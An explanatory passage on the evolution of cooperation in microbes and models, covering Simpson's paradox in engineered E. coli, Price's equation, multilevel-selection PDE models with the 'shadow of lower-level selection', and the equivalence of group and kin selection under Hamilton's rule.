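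Producers that had evolved without non-producers did about as well against the original non-producers as those that had evolved alongside them. The change therefore looks like a general adaptation to life on sucrose, which did not require non-producers. It doesn't fully explain the rise to 70%, since the evolved producers only kept their share in the one-day contests.

This experiment was probably not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. The non-producers could not grow on 0.2% sucrose by themselves, which makes P practically zero. Producers could, so a producer among non-producers would have to lose nearly everything it released for S to be as low as P. (MacLean and colleagues' non-producers did grow by themselves, but on at least ten times as much sucrose and with a different strain.)

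In the donation game too, a cooperator who keeps more than a fraction c/b of the benefit no longer has a reason to defect. For example, if b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator who keeps 40% of b and gives the partner the rest gains 0.2, and the partner gains 1.8. Their total gain is still 2, the same as when the partner received the whole benefit.

By the donation game's definition, such a player no longer makes a sacrifice, but does something profitable that also helps the partner. Raj and Saini call the spread of producers a spread of cooperation, but acknowledge that keeping more of the sugar reduces the extent of cooperation. So the number of producers can rise while each gives less away.

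## Can competition between groups outweigh defection inside them?

Defectors can outgrow cooperators in every group while the cooperators' share of the whole population rises. This happens if groups with more cooperators grow fast enough to make up for the share that cooperators lose within each group. Biologists have produced the effect in bacteria, and a mathematical model shows how strong competition between groups must be for cooperation to survive. But even very strong competition between groups doesn't always produce the highest average payoff.

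### Simpson's paradox

Chuang et al. (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, use three imaginary groups of equal size to illustrate how competition between groups can outweigh defection inside them. Producers make something that helps everyone in their group, and nonproducers use it without making any.

| Producers at the start | Producers at the end | Growth of the group |
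|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70% | 4.5 times |
| 50% | 45% | 3 times |
| 25% | 20% | 1.5 times |

If each group starts with 100 members, 150 of the 300 individuals are producers, or 50%. At the end, the groups have 450, 300 and 150 members, of whom 315, 135 and 30 are producers. The overall share of producers has risen to 53.3% (480 of 900), although their share has fallen by five percentage points in every group.

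Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Cooperation in microbial communities and their biotechnological applications* retells a well-known case from the University of California, Berkeley, whose graduate school accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants in the early 1970s. The departments showed no bias against women, but the overall rates looked biased because most women had applied to the most competitive departments.

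A short derivation shows when producers increase overall. Let p_i be the share of producers in group i at the start, Δp_i the change in that share, and w_i the factor by which the group grows. Angle brackets stand for the average over all groups, which start at the same size. The overall share is p = ⟨p_i⟩ at the start, and at the end it is

p′ = ⟨w_i(p_i + Δp_i)⟩ / ⟨w_i⟩

Multiplying both sides by ⟨w_i⟩ and subtracting ⟨w_i⟩p gives

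⟨w_i⟩Δp = (⟨w_i p_i⟩ − ⟨w_i⟩⟨p_i⟩) + ⟨w_i Δp_i⟩

The expression in brackets is the covariance of growth and producer share, which is positive if groups with more producers grow more. The last term is the loss of producers inside the groups, weighted by how much each group grows. Producers increase overall if the covariance is larger than this loss. The equation is a form of the one George Price published in 1970, which biologists now use widely.

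In the example, the covariance is 0.25 and the loss is 0.15. Dividing the difference of 0.1 by the average growth of 3 gives the rise of 3.3 percentage points. If the groups had grown 3.9, 3 and 2.1 times, the covariance would have equaled the loss of 0.15, and the overall share would have stayed at 50%. If all three groups had tripled, the share would have fallen to 45%.

The rise in producers can't last if the groups are never re-formed, because nonproducers eventually take over each one. Mixing all the groups and dividing the mixture into identical new ones doesn't help, since the covariance is then zero. Producers can keep increasing only if new groups that differ in composition form repeatedly.

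### Two strains of engineered bacteria

Chuang et al. built a system with these properties from the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The producers make a signalling molecule that passes through cell membranes and switches on an antibiotic resistance gene. The nonproducers have the resistance gene but don't make the molecule. A fluorescent protein marks the producers, so a machine can count the two types. The researchers preferred an artificial system because natural bacteria may have evolved ways to keep nonproducers from spreading.

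In the antibiotic, a culture of nonproducers alone grew more slowly than one of producers alone, but it grew faster when the researchers added the molecule. They grew cultures with twelve proportions of producers, from 0 to 100%, in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. They did this 21 times. Nonproducers outgrew producers at every proportion in the mixed cultures, although cultures with very few producers grew so little that their composition hardly changed. Cultures that started with a higher proportion of producers grew larger (correlation 0.988).

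Finally, the researchers pooled equal volumes of the ten mixed cultures. In the 19 trials where they measured the pool, the overall share of producers had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage points, with little variation between trials. The rise matched what they had calculated from the growth of the separate cultures.

The researchers chose groups with very different compositions in this first experiment, but left the composition to chance in a second. They diluted an even mixture of the two strains so strongly that each of 288 small wells received only a few cells, let these multiply, added the antibiotic and pooled the wells. Producers increased when there were few enough founders per well.

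Groups with fewer founders vary more in their share of producers, for the same reason that small samples are unreliable. If k cells found a group at random, the variance of its producer share is p(1 − p)/k, so it is 50 times larger with two founders than with 100. With 2.5 founders per well on average, about 8% of the wells stay empty, and 22% of the occupied wells start from one cell and so contain a single type. Producers in these wells have no nonproducers to feed.

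The researchers repeated the second experiment for five rounds, using the pooled bacteria from each round to found the next groups. They started with 10% producers and used an average of two to three founders per well. By the end, producers made up more than 95% of the population. They would have declined in a well-mixed culture under the same antibiotic.

### When the effect disappears

Producers increase only if the researchers stop the growth early enough. If the bacteria grow until they can grow no further, a culture that started with 20% producers ends up about as large as one that started with 80%, so the covariance vanishes and only the losses inside the groups remain. Producers also fail to increase if the groups have too many founders, because the groups' compositions are then too similar.

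In nature, bacteria often live in biofilms, layers of cells that contain small colonies. Some cells leave these colonies to start new ones. This resembles the cycle of growth, mixing and regrouping in the laboratory, so biologists suspected that Simpson's paradox might explain cooperation in biofilms. *Simpson's Paradox, Cooperation and Individuality in Bacterial Biofilms* (2015) describes a test with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which secretes molecules that capture iron. In small colonies, the researchers tracked normal bacteria and mutants that don't make these molecules, and found no evidence of the paradox.

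The arithmetic above assumes that all members of a group benefit equally from what the producers make. In these colonies the mutants occupied the interior, so they may not have received as much iron as the producers. It was also unclear which bacteria belonged to a group, because the iron-capturing molecules help only where they are concentrated enough, and that area changes as the colony grows. This one negative result doesn't rule out the paradox in other natural bacteria, but the best evidence for it still comes from groups that researchers assembled.

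Some populations might create the necessary differences between groups without an experimenter's help. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, modified the *E. coli* system so that the shared molecule protects cells from an antibiotic that kills them instead of slowing their growth. In their computer model, the population repeatedly divides into random groups and mixes again. When cheaters spread, less of the molecule is available and the population collapses. The few survivors then form very small groups, and by chance some contain only cooperators. These groups grow, the population recovers, and cheaters begin to spread again.

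In the laboratory, Moreno-Fenoll and colleagues tested two doses of the antibiotic on populations that began with 20% producers (the cooperators). The higher dose caused a deeper collapse, so the next groups consisted of very few cells, often of the same type. Groups of pure cooperators recovered far more often than groups of pure cheaters, so cooperators typically increased when the researchers combined the results. However, the researchers followed only a few complete populations through the second round and inferred the rest from the pure groups. They also did not observe the repeated cycles that their model predicts.

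### A model of groups that copy themselves

The bacteria in these experiments all mix between rounds. Cooney and colleagues instead model groups that stay separate but compete. When an individual reproduces, its offspring replaces a random member of the same group. Sometimes a whole group copies itself, with the same share of cooperators, and the copy replaces another group. This can represent a group that splits while another dies out, or a group that adopts another's way of life. Individuals with higher payoffs reproduce faster, and groups with higher average payoffs copy themselves faster.

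If there are very many groups and each is very large, one can describe them by a density u(t, x), which gives the relative number of groups with a share x of cooperators at time t. The density changes according to

∂u/∂t = −∂/∂x[x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)u] + λu[G(x) − Ḡ]

The first term describes selection within groups. Each group's share of cooperators, x, changes at the rate x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D), as in the replicator equation. In the donation game f_C − f_D is −c, so every mixed group moves towards full defection. With c = 1, the share falls at a rate of 0.25 in a group that is half cooperators and about 0.01 in a group that is 99% cooperators. The derivative in front gives the rate at which groups arrive at a given composition from above, minus the rate at which they leave it.

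The second term describes selection between groups. Ḡ is the average of G(x) over all groups. Groups with an average payoff above Ḡ become more numerous, and groups below it become rarer.

The number λ is the strength of selection between groups relative to selection within them. It is larger if groups copy themselves more often or if their success depends more on payoff, and smaller if individual reproduction depends more on payoff.

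The result also depends on how many groups start close to full cooperation, and a number θ in the model describes this. A larger θ means fewer such groups. If θ = 1, about 1% of the groups start with more than 99% cooperators, as they would if all compositions were equally common. If θ = 2, only about 0.01% do.

### How strong must competition between groups be?

Cooperation survives in the long run if λ exceeds the threshold

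λ* = θ(f_D(1) − f_C(1)) / (G(1) − G(0))

The difference in the numerator is a defector's advantage in a group of cooperators, and the denominator is the advantage of an all-cooperator group over an all-defector group. In the donation game these are c and b − c, so the threshold λ* is θc/(b − c). With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, λ* is 0.5.

Following the groups close to full cooperation shows where the formula comes from. In such a group the few defectors multiply at a rate of c, so a group with at most 1% defectors at time t must have started with at most about e^(−ct) times 1%. The fraction of groups that started this close to full cooperation shrinks like e^(−θct) as t grows, so selection within groups removes highly cooperative groups at a rate of θc. These groups also copy themselves faster than all-defector groups, by λ(b − c). Cooperation survives if λ(b − c) is greater than θc.

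In *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection*, Cooney and Mori (2022) proved that such a threshold exists for any starting distribution. Their proof requires only that defectors do better than cooperators inside every mixed group and that all-cooperator groups do better than all-defector groups, so it isn't limited to the donation game.

Above the threshold, the average payoff over all groups tends to

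G(1) − (θ/λ)(f_D(1) − f_C(1))

which is 2 − θ/λ in the running example.

| λ | Long-run average payoff if θ = 1 | Long-run average payoff if θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

At λ = 2 and θ = 1, the average payoff is therefore 1.5 out of a possible 2, and three quarters of all individuals cooperate. The share of cooperators, x, still varies widely between groups. Its density settles at 3x², so about 27% of the groups have more than 90% cooperators and 12.5% have fewer than half. The share of cooperators still falls within every mixed group, but copies of the more cooperative groups keep replacing the others.

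The table also shows that the starting distribution matters forever, which is an artefact of assuming infinitely many, infinitely large groups. No real population has groups arbitrarily close to full cooperation without reaching it. Cooney and colleagues therefore also give a result for m groups of n individuals, in which selection within groups is much faster than selection between them. In the donation game, cooperators are more likely to take over the population than defectors if the relative strength of selection between groups exceeds

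W* = (n − 1)c / ((m − 2)(b − c))

With b = 3 and c = 1, this threshold is 0.56 for ten groups of ten. It rises to 6.2 for ten groups of 100 and falls to 0.05 for 100 groups of ten. Many small groups thus favour cooperation much more than a few large ones do. Neither version includes migration between groups, which would bring defectors into cooperative groups and make the groups more alike.

### Combining group competition with other mechanisms

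Competition between groups can work together with the mechanisms that support cooperation inside a group. With b = 3, c = 1, θ = 1 and λ = 0.25, group competition is too weak by itself, since λ is below 0.5. Assortment is also too weak by itself if individuals meet their own type with an extra probability r = 0.2, since cooperators in a single group would need 1/3. Together they are enough, because assortment reduces a defector's advantage in a group from 1 to c − rb = 0.4, which lowers the threshold on λ to 0.2.

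Some mechanisms combine less well with competition between groups. When members of a single group interact only with their neighbours on a network, some rules of reproduction favour cooperation most if each individual has very few neighbours. But Cooney and colleagues found that under the same rules, very small neighbourhoods can raise the threshold when groups compete strongly.

More generous cooperators can also lower a population's average payoff. In another version of the model, cooperators choose how much effort to make, and defectors make none. A group whose members all make an effort e has an average payoff of e(10 − e), which peaks at 25 when e = 5. But defectors gain more from exploiting generous cooperators. If λ = 1 and θ = 1, the long-run average payoff is e(10 − 2e) when cooperation can survive. Cooperators with an effort of 5 then die out, and the payoff is 0, while cooperators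 with an effort of 2.5 persist, and the average payoff is 12.5.

*Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) models groups whose members can contribute different amounts. If payoffs affect reproduction only weakly, selection within a group lowers the average contribution at a rate roughly proportional to the cost of contributing and to the variance of the members' contributions. Cooperation therefore declines faster when members differ more. In the bacterial experiments, differences between groups reversed the decline.

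### The shadow of lower-level selection

However strong the competition between groups (λ) is, the long-run average payoff in this model never exceeds G(1), the payoff of an all-cooperator group. In the donation game, no group does better than that. But in games where the best group contains some defectors, the population can't reach the best average payoff. Cooney and colleagues call this the "shadow of lower-level selection".

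In the example with an interaction term of d = −1.5, an all-cooperator group gets an average payoff of 0.5, and the best group, with two thirds cooperators, gets 0.67. A defector among cooperators has an advantage of c − d = 2.5, so with θ = 1 the threshold on λ is 2.5/0.5 = 5. The average payoff is 0.25 at λ = 10 and 0.475 at λ = 100. As λ increases further, the average approaches 0.5, so it stays below the best group's 0.67.

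Even strong competition doesn't fill the population with lasting copies of the best group, which has two thirds cooperators. Defectors multiply inside that group and inside all of its copies. Only groups very close to full cooperation lose their cooperators slowly enough to supply the population with cooperative groups indefinitely. All other groups eventually descend from these, so the population as a whole can't grow faster than an all-cooperator group does.

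The groups' composition ends up further from the optimum than their average payoff does. As λ grows, the groups gather at a share of cooperators that gives the same average payoff as full cooperation but is below the share that maximizes it. For d = −1.5, they gather at one third cooperators, half of the best share. Defectors in such a group get 1, while cooperators get −0.5, less than they would get if everyone defected. With payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0, the groups gather at two thirds cooperators instead of the best share of 5/6. Their average payoff approaches 3, slightly below the maximum of 3.08.

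The ceiling applies to the long run, so a population that starts with many groups near the best composition can do better than G(1) for a while. Cooney and Mori also proved that the ceiling holds for the time-averaged payoff from any starting distribution with few enough groups at full cooperation (θ above 0).

### Contests between pairs of groups

In the model so far, a group's rate of copying depends only on its own average payoff. But when groups fight or compete for the same territory, their success also depends on the opponent. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (Alexiou and Cooney, 2024) represents this with contests between random pairs of groups. The group with the higher average payoff is more likely to win, and a copy of the winner replaces the loser.

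If the chance of winning rises linearly with the difference in payoff, this model is equivalent to the earlier one and the ceiling holds. Alexiou and Cooney were more interested in rules that break this equivalence, such as an S-shaped curve, where adding to an already large advantage makes little difference. They simulated a game in which groups with 75% cooperators do best. As competition between groups became stronger, the average share of cooperators approached 50%, the share at which a group has the same payoff as an all-cooperator group. The shadow therefore seems to persist, but the evidence is limited to simulations and a formula that the two researchers conjecture but have not proved.

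By this formula, λ must exceed θ times a defector's advantage, divided by the difference between an all-cooperator group's chances of winning and losing against an all-defector group. That difference can't be more than 1, so with c = 1 and θ = 1, the threshold can't fall below 1, however large b is. In the earlier model, raising b from 3 to 30 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.03. (λ has a slightly different meaning in the two models, so it's better to compare how the thresholds change than to compare their values.) Once cooperative groups win nearly every contest, making cooperation more productive doesn't help them, and only more frequent contests would.

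Cooperation has much better prospects if it is stable once everyone in a group cooperates, as it can be when people play repeatedly and stop helping defectors. All-cooperator groups then don't decay, so competition between groups only has to spread them. Alexiou and Cooney proved that in such games even very weak competition eventually leads to full cooperation, as long as some groups start with enough cooperators.

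Punishment could provide this stability, but it can also lower average payoff. Cooney (2024), in *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model*, added cooperators who give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors. When contests between groups depended on average payoff, strengthening punishment sometimes lowered the long-run average payoff at first, then raised it as punishment grew stronger still. Increasing the payoff that punishers gave up could increase their share of the population, though at a lower average payoff.

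### Group selection or kin selection?

Biologists disagree about what to call these processes. Some call them group selection, or multilevel selection, because cooperative groups outgrow less cooperative ones. Others prefer the term kin selection, in which cooperators benefit because the individuals they help tend to carry the same genes. These biologists consider it redundant to speak of selection between groups, since the payoffs of individuals can explain the result.

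For the donation game, one can show that the two accounts give the same answer. Suppose that cooperators make up a share p of the population, that their share x varies between groups with variance V, and that payoffs are growth rates. Selection between groups raises the overall share of cooperators at the rate (b − c)V, which is the covariance of G(x) and x. Selection within groups lowers it at the rate c⟨x(1 − x)⟩, which equals c[p(1 − p) − V]. The net rate of change is bV − cp(1 − p), so cooperators increase if

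V / (p(1 − p)) > c/b

The left side is 0 if all groups have the same composition and 1 if every group consists of a single type. It also equals the average share of cooperators in a cooperator's group minus the average share in a defector's group. This difference is r, the extra chance of meeting one's own type, so the condition is Hamilton's rule, rb > c.

For example, suppose half the groups have 90% cooperators and half have 10%. With b = 3 and c = 1, defectors earn 1 more than cooperators in each group. But most cooperators live in the 90% groups and most defectors in the 10% groups, so cooperators earn 1.46 on average and defectors 0.54. Here r is 0.64, well above the required 1/3. If equal numbers of groups had 75%, 50% and 25% cooperators, r would be only 1/6, and cooperators would decline. For large groups that grow from k random founders, r is 1/k on average, so cooperators would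 increase with two founders per group, hold steady with three and decline with more.

*Understanding microbial cooperation* (Damore and Gore, 2012) likewise concludes that the two methods are equivalent "when applied correctly and under certain assumptions". Damore and Gore argue that every mechanism that rescues cooperators who would otherwise lose does so by making them interact more with each other. This is called relatedness in kin selection and variance between groups in group selection. Relatedness (r) in this sense doesn't require a family tree. If ten genetically uniform colonies grow in ten separate test tubes, r is 1.

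The two accounts are equivalent, but neither is a good tool for predicting how a population will evolve. Damore and Gore point out that Price's equation gives only the present speed and direction of change, because the covariance changes as the population evolves. Hamilton's rule can hold in general if b and c are estimated statistically from the population, but their values then change with its composition. Damore and Gore recommend modelling the particular system directly for microbes, because selection is strong and benefits are rarely proportional to the number of producers.

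A small interaction term is enough to cause this problem. If b = 3, c = 1, r = 0.4 and d = −0.4, cooperators spread only until they make up a sixth of the population, although the simple rule predicts that they will always spread because rb (1.2) is greater than c. Cooperators lose part of the benefit when they meet each other, which happens more often as they become more common.

*Cooperation and Hamilton's rule in a simple synthetic microbial system* (2010) tested Hamilton's rule directly with *E. coli* strains of this kind, using producers and nonproducers of a shared growth-enhancing molecule. It measured and controlled the quantities in the rule, which is very hard to do in natural populations. The bacteria's growth was not proportional to the amount of the shared molecule, so no single value of b describes the benefit at every concentration.

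Hamilton's rule can still be right about the broad pattern. Simonet and McNally (2021), in *Kin selection explains the evolution of cooperation in the gut microbiota*, compared bacterial species from the human gut and found that relatedness predicted how many genes for cooperative behaviour they had. This is good evidence that assortment matters outside the laboratory, but it doesn't distinguish kin selection from group selection. Higher relatedness within groups also means more variance between them, so a biologist who explained cooperation by group selection would have expected the same result.
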